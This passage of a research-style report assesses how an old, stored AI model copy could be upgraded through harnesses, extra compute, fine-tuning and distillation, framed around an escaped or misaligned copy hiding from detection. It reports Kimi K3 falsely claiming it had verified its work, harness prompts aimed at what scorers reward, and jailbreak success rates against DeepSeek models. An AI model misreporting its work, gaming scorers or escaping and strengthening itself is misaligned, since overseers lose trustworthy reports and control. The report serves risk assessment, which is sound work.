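Hu and colleagues then added parts to the simple loop one at a time, using the two strongest models and all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A subagent is a separate run that starts with a fresh context, does one job and reports back. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

| Addition to the simple loop | Qwen3.7-Max (42.88 alone) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (45.14 alone) |
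|---|---|---|
| Subagents for particular jobs, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| A to-do list | small gain | small gain |
| Written guides that the model can load when it needs them | smaller gain | larger gain |
| General software-engineering subagents | loss | loss |
| Trimming the context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
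| All of the above | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's harness) instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

For Qwen3.7-Max, the two most useful parts add a total of 10.5 points when tested separately, but the full set adds only 7.4. Part of the shortfall may come from the two harmful parts, which the full set also includes. The useful parts probably also overlap, since file tools and a subagent that compares outputs can both prevent the same mistake.

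The full set improved how the models divided their effort. On one task, Qwen3.7-Max tested the original program 133 times in the simple loop, and its own version passed 25 percent of the final checks. With the full set, it ran 43 tests and passed 68 percent. On another task, it began writing after only 3 tests in the simple loop. With the full set, it ran 45 tests, and its score rose from 62 to 75 percent. Longer prompts were not the main source of the extra points. The full set increased the text the models read by 16 percent for Qwen3.7-Max and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though tool calls rose by 131 and 84 percent, respectively.

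### Gaps of 48 points and of almost nothing

These gains are moderate, but other comparisons have found much larger and much smaller ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results, published on the same day, from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent in a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

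More reasoning did not make up for the weaker harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the better harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also benefited from harness changes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled its score.

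The gaps can be just as large in software repair. Zhang and colleagues cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. Switching from SWE-agent to a general-purpose harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 percent to 34 percent, GPT-5's from 46 percent to 12 percent, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 percentage points.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) found very little difference between harnesses. The study gave agents 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Three of the models were run in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in their own developer's harness (for Claude, this was also Claude Code). Each model had three attempts at every task. Counting only the best attempt, no model's average score across the tasks varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale from 0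 to 1.

METR has also considered whether its choice of harness affects its time horizons. It mostly uses two relatively simple harnesses of its own, and some readers suspect that commercial products would produce much better results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that in earlier tests with several Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's harness, were "probably not better than our own scaffolds". METR ran the new comparison to check this on its expanded set of tasks.

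### Why the results disagree

How much a model gains from a better harness depends heavily on how bad the other one was. The general-purpose harness on the leaderboard was evidently a poor way to repair software, since GPT-5 could solve 46 percent of the tasks but solved only 12 percent with it. Li, Yang and colleagues compared finished products that many engineers had already improved, and METR's harnesses had also had years of work. A dormant copy probably ran in a competent harness before it went into storage, so the smaller gaps in these two comparisons are a better guide to its future gains. METR's work on GPT-4 in 2024 also fits this, since it added 8 points, which might have been chance.

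An assessor can often recognise a poor baseline by reading records of failed runs. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined failures across 66 combinations of models and harnesses. OpenHands shuts down a run after repeated identical errors. This ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept sending an editing command without the text to insert. In PI, 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never finished. A programmer can fix problems like these fairly easily, for example by adding a time limit or a clearer error message.

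Other failures are harder to fix with a harness. Kimi K3 failed 45 of the 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line jobs, when it ran in the openJiuwen harness. In 35 of these failures, it finished by reporting that it had verified every requirement. The harness had a feature that prompted it to check its work again, but the feature did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs the researchers examined. Kimi tended to repeat the same faulty test. If most of an old model's failures are like this, a better harness may not help it much.

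A harness can also suit one model and not another. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57 percent in OpenHands and 30 percent in PI, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 49 percent in OpenHands and 60 percent in PI. PI has no default time limit for commands, but this mattered less for Astra because it set its own limits on most of them. On *PolyWorkBench*, a benchmark of multilingual office work (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8's scores across four harnesses ranged from 0.698 in Codex to 0.923 in Claude Code. The scores of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, varied by only 0.009 across the same four.

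A developer's own harness is a sensible place to start, but it isn't always the best. In the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Codex never gave Astra its highest score, and Claude Code was best for Claude on only two of three benchmarks. An assessor should try several harnesses and use the old model's best result with software from its own time as the baseline. Otherwise, an apparent upgrade might only correct a bad match between model and harness. The ARC-AGI-3 gap is partly an example of this, since the better harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

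The best score from several harnesses is likely to be too high, because the scores are noisy. Li, Zhou and colleagues counted one run per task, and a 5-point difference on Terminal-Bench 4 is only about three tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues made three attempts and found that the harness affected average scores more than best scores. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its developer's own harness, mainly because its performance became more consistent. Consistency helps when a model has only one attempt, but it matters less when the model can try repeatedly and someone can tell which attempt worked.

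The gap between models also depends on the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored up to 63 percent on TUA-Bench, a set of general computer tasks, where the best result for any model was 69 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4, it solved between 2 and 6 of the 63 tasks, depending on the harness, while Astra solved up to 38. None of the four harnesses closed that gap, and testing V4 Pro only on TUA-Bench would have greatly underestimated it.

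This is also a reason to be cautious about Zhang and colleagues' main claim, that the harness often affects an agent's performance more than the model does. They limit the claim to long tasks and to leading models of comparable ability, and explicitly exclude cases where one model is dramatically more capable than the others. A comparison between a five-year-old model and a new one could easily be such a case.

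### Automated search for better harnesses

Fitting a harness to an old model used to require engineers, and few would bother with an obsolete model. Newer AI systems can now do some of this work. Li, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a harness for a weaker model, LongCat-2.0. Claude studied LongCat's behaviour on three tasks and revised the harness four times. It changed only the standing instructions and a few automatic prompts, and left the model's weights as they were.

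The new instructions told the agent to find out what the scoring program rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to restore its best version before finishing. LongCat's average score on the three tasks rose by 0.12. On other tasks of the same kind it rose by 0.06, and the same harness raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.03. Scores on unrelated kinds of task did not clearly improve.

Much of the improvement seems to have been specific to the three tasks used in the search, since the gains on new tasks were smaller. A broader search might generalise better, but the researchers did not test this. Zhang and colleagues cite another automated method that raised GPT-5.4's score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. Neither experiment used a model several generations out of date.

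A newer model could also write advice for an old one, but the advice may not suit the old model. In a separate experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues had models write short lessons from one completed task and use them on others. The average score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had started lowest, rose by 0.093, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Lessons written by GLM-5.2 helped GLM-5.2 but not LongCat, a weaker model. LongCat and GLM-5.2 are close contemporaries, though, and advice from a model five years newer might be much better, or much harder for the old model to use.

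A harness can also pass the difficult parts of a task to a newer model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent design, describes systems that assign planning, coding and checking to different models. An old model in such a system might appear greatly improved while contributing very little. To estimate its contribution fairly, an assessor has to replace it with a trivial model and see how much of the score remains.

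### Models older than the tool format

Modern harnesses usually require tool calls in a strict format, and developers train their models to produce it. An older model without this training might write a sensible command in ordinary prose, which the harness would reject. The easiest fix is a simpler harness that accepts plain terminal commands, with an example in the prompt. A translation program could also turn the model's text into proper calls, as long as the text makes the intended action clear.

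Context window size is a more serious limit. In Hu and colleagues' ProgramBench runs with the simple loop, Qwen3.7-Max processed an average of about 38,000 tokens at each step, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 71,000. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 at its release. A harness for such a model would have to discard most of the history, and trimming lowered scores even for models with much larger context windows. A harness can't enlarge the window, though better summaries and notes on disk might recover some of the loss.

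The most encouraging evidence for weaker models comes from *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which describes a harness built for small models that run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in it, compared with 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. In those three, 53 of 54 runs ended prematurely, within two minutes, though the time limit was at least ninety minutes.

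Mingbird's most important feature is a set of checks that reject a model's claim to have finished when, for example, the required file doesn't exist. Turning off five of the six interventions Mingbird makes at the end of a task lowered scores by 0.152 on 18 tasks that weren't used in its design. Putting the same instruction in the prompt, without having the harness enforce it, did not close the gap.

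This complicates the idea of a minimum ability, because software built around a weak model's particular weaknesses may help it a great deal even if OpenCode doesn't help it at all. But Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the main benchmark, and their small models are recent ones whose developers probably trained them to use tools. A large model from 2023 might have more knowledge but perform worse as an agent.

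For a model of that age, a harness made for its successors could easily add nothing. A harness built for the old model might help a lot on tasks where it stops early, repeats itself or formats its commands badly. It would probably help much less on long, open-ended tasks that need good judgement and a large context. A model stored in 2026 would be easier to get working, because its developers have already trained it on tool calls and someone could keep or rebuild the harness it used. For the same reason, it has less to gain from this kind of upgrade.

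## Giving the model more computation per task

Some of the difference in scores between harnesses comes from speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points more in Codex than in a simpler harness under the normal time limits. When the researchers extended the limits by up to 32 times, most of the gap disappeared.

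More computation is the simplest upgrade for a stored model, since it needs little new software. The operator can use it serially, on one long attempt in which the model tests and revises its work, or in parallel, on many separate attempts from which the operator chooses one result.

### Many attempts and a perfect checker

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

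1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The extra attempts make a nearly useless model fairly dependable, as long as something can pick out the correct answer. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help.

A benchmark average can hide those zeros. A model that scores 2 percent might have a 4 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each task would solve 98 percent of the first half and none of the second, or 49 percent overall. If the model had a 2 percent chance on every task, the total would be 87 percent.

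Real models behave more like this second case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each software repair task in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9 percent of the tasks with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43 percent with one. It failed every attempt on the other 44 percent, whereas a model with a 15.9 percent chance on every task would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of tasks solved often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts.

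Repeated attempts can widen or narrow the gap between an old model and a new one. Suppose the old model has a 2 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt and the new one has a 30 percent chance, a gap of 28 points. With ten attempts each, the old model reaches 18 percent and the new one 97, a gap of 79 points. With a hundred each, the old model reaches 87 percent and the new one is almost certain to succeed, so the gap shrinks to 13 points. If the old model had no chance of solving the task, more attempts would only widen the gap.

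### Checkers that make mistakes

All of these figures assume a perfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the 2 percent model produces an average of 2 right answers and 98 wrong ones, and the checker accepts about 5 of the wrong ones. Only about 29 percent of the accepted answers are right:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

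Making 1,000 attempts instead produces ten times as many accepted answers, but the same proportion are right. Most accepted answers would be right only if the checker passed no more than about 2 percent of wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem on two sets of simple programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no number of attempts would have let those models match GPT-4o, even if computation had been free.

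Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when each wrong program that passes the tests does harm. It was often below 10, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to have passed by luck. When a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for some weak models was zero.

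Better tests could raise this limit, since most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Someone running an old model years later could use a newer one to write better tests or check the answers. Some of the improvement would then come from the newer model, as it does when a harness passes work to one.

Repeated attempts are also much more useful when the results are easy to check. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a timing test can show whether a program has become faster. It is much harder to check whether a plan will keep an escaped model hidden for a year. The model also couldn't try a hundred such plans and keep the best, because one failure might expose it.

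### Voting, and splitting a task into small steps

Majority voting doesn't need a checker. The model answers the same question many times, and the harness takes the most common answer. This can work even when most answers are wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, the right one will almost always win a large vote. But if the model makes the same mistake 50 percent of the time, adding votes makes that mistake more certain to win.

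Voting therefore tends to help with questions a model can nearly answer already. Stroebl and colleagues cite earlier work in which voting lowered scores on hard tasks. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) found that in several tests, accuracy from voting levelled off or fluctuated as the number of answers grew. Testing the separate claims within each answer gave steadier improvement. Simple voting is also hard to use on long answers such as whole programs, because two correct programs rarely match.

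Voting is more impressive when applied to every small step of a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks, because a single wrong move spoils everything after it.

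The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, in a system that worked as follows:

1. The system gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to contain mistakes.
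3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It uses the winning position as the starting point for the next step, with a fresh context.

If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets ahead by k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The task succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. If each answer has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, a model without voting has practically no chance of finishing a million steps. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 percent. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini finished the puzzle without an error.

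This result is encouraging for upgrading old models, since extra computation let a weak model outlast much stronger ones. But the puzzle was almost ideal for the method, because the prompt contained a correct strategy, each step was easy, and the model needed only a short description of the position. The errors were also nearly independent. When the researchers ran 10,000 sample steps twice, no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. If p in the formula were below 50 percent, extra votes would make the result worse.

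Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (thinking of one), and this experiment tested only execution. They report promising early results from having the model split up a task itself, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which is also easy to divide into steps. An old copy could probably use this method to carry out a very long routine procedure. There is much less reason to think voting would help it choose a good procedure in an unfamiliar situation.

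### One long attempt

When a model makes separate attempts at a task, it can't learn from the earlier ones. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares several ways of using the same number of tokens with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, making separate attempts and keeping the best solved 80 percent of the tasks, while a loop in which the model received feedback and revised its program solved 58 percent. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93 percent and separate attempts 78 percent. With 20,000, the methods that used feedback solved between 98 and 100 percent, while separate attempts and longer reasoning without feedback had levelled off well below that. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the reversal is too large to depend on one or two of them.

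Long attempts eventually lose their advantage too. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. These problems have no final answer, so the researchers could track each agent's best solution as it improved. They expressed the improvement in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

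Taking the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in the number of attempts. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so if one group has ten times as many attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that it contains the best one. At first, several agents improved faster than this rate by building on their own work. Later, all of them improved more slowly than that, so it would have been better to spend the tokens on new attempts.

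On one shape-packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. The result was 264 points better than one long session and 355 better than ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82 and 89 percent of comparisons, respectively. In a programming competition, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook agents whose progress had flattened within a day.

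Liu and colleagues link the slowdown to having to summarise earlier work once the context window fills up. An old model with a small window might therefore do better to start afresh after far fewer tokens than the tens of millions that recent agents can use, though the study didn't test old models.

Comparisons between stronger and weaker recent models suggest that a model's skill matters as well as how much compute it gets. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit-layout benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using about 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using about 35 million. In the Terminal-Bench audit, three small open models solved many more tasks with extra time, but their results levelled off below those of the larger models. Some of the smallest models' runs still hit the time limit, so more time might have helped them a little.

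### What the UK AI Security Institute tested

The most direct evidence about older and newer models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading AI systems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. The paper also includes earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 small hacking puzzles, and for five models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

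Every model in the main experiment ran in the same simple harness, which summarised earlier work when the context grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run. Feedback showed whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and only confirmed that the system had saved the answer in the other half. A run stopped early if the model kept submitting the same answer. There were five runs for each combination of model, task and feedback type.

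Budgets went up to 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment, 50 million on the hacking puzzles and 100 million on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the average score improved beyond the largest budget that evaluators usually allow:

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
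| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line jobs | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two results near zero have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already large, and the study less than doubled it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold, but the models barely improved. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback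 is weak or absent.

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, by 10 or 11 points either side of the average. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. Counting only the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, so someone using the model without a good way to check its answers would see smaller gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25 points when the model was told which ones were wrong and 9 points when it wasn't.

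McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Ten runs raised the average score from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks, using ten runs added only 3 to 6 points, and only near the largest budgets, because a short run often ended before the model had made much progress. These figures assume that the best of the ten results is always chosen.

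Older models gained more than newer ones from splitting one long run into several short ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Parallel attempts can therefore narrow the gap between generations, partly because newer models already solve many of the tasks on their first attempt.

### Older models usually level off sooner

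With longer runs, though, newer models tend to benefit more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off before most of the later ones. On TerminalBench and the hacking puzzles, every model was still improving at the largest budget, but newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between a model's release date and this gain, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one, was 0.94 on the hacking puzzles and 0.6 on the other two benchmarks.

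Giving an old model and a new one the same larger compute budget therefore tends to widen the gap between them, which is the study's most important finding for a dormant copy.

The finding doesn't apply to every task. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found little or no relationship between a model's age and how much it gained from extra tokens. Levelling off can also have more than one cause. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, stopped improving because the remaining steps were apparently too hard for it. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off only after completing a large share of the steps.

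To find out what had improved between generations, McFadyen and colleagues divided progress into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks a model can solve at all. To exclude lucky successes, a task counted only if the model solved it in at least two runs.
- **Reliability** is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

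Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On FrontierMath, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. It rose by 49 points on the hacking puzzles, 25 on TerminalBench and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking puzzles, most of the improvement was on harder tasks.

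Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, but did not clearly improve on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest to solve a hacking puzzle.

More computation can compensate for some of these differences. If an old model succeeds on a task 20 percent of the time, ten attempts and a perfect checker raise its chance of success to 89 percent, which makes up for poor reliability. A larger budget makes up for poor efficiency. But neither helps much with tasks the old model still can't solve, and one of the main reasons the newer models did better was that they could solve tasks the older ones couldn't.

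An old model can sometimes do more with a larger token budget, since a task that looks impossible at 1 million tokens may only need 20 million. An assessor can therefore conclude that a task is beyond the model only if the model still fails after extra tokens stop improving its results. Failure at a small fixed budget is much weaker evidence.

### Cyber tasks and the cost of a run

AISI had found signs of the same pattern earlier, in work with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* compares models from before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed each run up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns (rounds of the agent loop). Both groups did better with larger budgets, but the newer models gained more and could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

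Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on AISI's tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Agents built on earlier models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so with a larger budget they mostly used more tokens on attempts that still failed. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the change came from the models and how much from the harnesses, but the comparison between models in similar harnesses suggests that the models mattered.

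AISI's later summary expresses the effect as a time horizon, here at an 80 percent success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the leading models at the time, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The gap between them therefore grew from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours. The ratio grew only from about 3 to about 3.5, which may not be a meaningful difference because the figures are so rough.

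An assessor could also mistake a larger token budget for a better model. If someone tested the 40-minute model with 2.5 million tokens before storing it and with 50 million five years later, it would appear six times as capable, even though it could have done as well on the first day with the larger budget. A fair baseline has to include the model's results at several budgets, up to the point where they level off.

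The token budget also affects how quickly models appear to become obsolete. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. These are short-term trends on narrow tasks, so extending them over five years would be unwise.

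Individual runs were cheap. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 for easy tasks and up to $20 for most harder ones, although a few approached $100. If a model succeeded in 2 percent of $10 runs, and a perfect checker could identify the successes, each success would cost an average of $500.

Irregular recommends this last measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. An operator can save money by stopping runs near the budget where the measure is lowest and starting new ones. For an old model that levels off early, that budget would probably be smaller.

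Longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than the trend AISI fitted to the data, so they are only a loose guide. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

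At AISI's prices, a billion tokens would cost very roughly $200 to $1,200. A well-funded operator could easily afford that for one project. Running thousands of copies continuously would be much more expensive, and the number of copies could depend more on available hardware than on the price per task.

### How far the findings apply to older models

The models in AISI's June study all came out between April 2025 and April 2026, so the study can't show what happens to a five-year gap between models. The main experiment had only six models from two companies, and its FrontierMath results came from just 12 problems.

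METR's 2024 work on GPT-4 allows a rough comparison over a longer period. The scores of its GPT-4 agents had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas all ten models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at 50 million. The tasks and harnesses differed, and a modern harness might help GPT-4 use a larger budget. But those factors alone can't easily explain a hundredfold difference, and the difference is consistent with AISI's results.

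A model stored in 2026 would start from a much better position than GPT-4 because it could already use tens of millions of tokens, so giving it a large token budget might reveal abilities that its developers never saw in tests that used fewer tokens. It is unclear how well it would use the token budgets of 2031 compared with models trained to work at that scale.

According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set of tests. It hasn't yet published the details, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. If they are real, an old copy could fall further behind on average and still be better than its successors at a few tasks. An assessor worried about a specific dangerous ability would have to test the copy on that ability directly, with enough computation per task for its results to level off.

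## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on old weights

Further training changes an old model's weights, so a model upgraded this way is frozen only in the loose sense. Anyone with a dormant copy can train it however they like, without the restrictions METR faced when fine-tuning GPT-4.

### Training on worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples of tasks paired with good responses. The training program has the model predict the response one token at a time, measures how much probability it gave to each correct token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Pre-training works the same way, but with far more text, chosen much less carefully.

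Fine-tuning needs examples, enough hardware to hold the model while its weights change, and someone who can tell when training is going wrong. It suits skills that are easy to demonstrate. For instance, a model that predates tool calls could learn the format a modern harness expects by imitating correct calls. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives a million prompts as a rough industry norm for doing such training very well, though it suggests most of the gain comes early.

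Low-rank adapters reduce the hardware needed. A model's weights form large grids of numbers, called matrices. Instead of changing a matrix W, an engineer can leave it fixed and train two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, they contain 256,000 numbers between them, or 0.4 percent as many. Training software keeps extra records for every number it changes, so adapters save a lot of memory, although the computer still has to hold and run the whole model. They also work with the other training methods below. An adapter this thin can change W in only 16 independent directions, which makes it better suited to adjusting a model's behaviour than to teaching it a large body of new material.

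Further training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. DeepSeek built a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, when neither model had a separate filter, prompts designed to get round safety training drew unsafe responses 36 percent of the time from V3 and 86 percent of the time from R1. An assessor therefore can't assume that a misaligned model will keep exactly the same tendencies after an upgrade.

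### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a reliable way to check answers, but no worked solutions. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer a score called its advantage.
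4. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits the size of each change to keep training stable.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

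DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model, which has 671 billion parameters. The training ran for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, and the model generated more than 5 million answers in total. Its score on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either.

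The base model has to be good enough already. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed because the models' answers grew longer but tended to repeat themselves. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, succeeded. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

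DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model came out. Newer base models may respond well to reinforcement learning partly because their training data includes text written by reasoning models. Qwen2-Math-7B couldn't have had that advantage, so its result is better evidence of how well reinforcement learning works on old weights. It still scored far below the larger models.

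### Learning from a newer model

In distillation, the operator collects a newer model's answers to many problems, preferably with its reasoning, and trains the old model on them. People don't have to write the examples, but the operator needs access to a stronger model.

DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) tried to get a similar effect with as little data as possible. They chose 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and paired them with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

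They also changed how the model ran. When it produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their software replaced the marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. The table compares the results with DeepSeek's for models of the same family and size. MATH-500 is another set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions.

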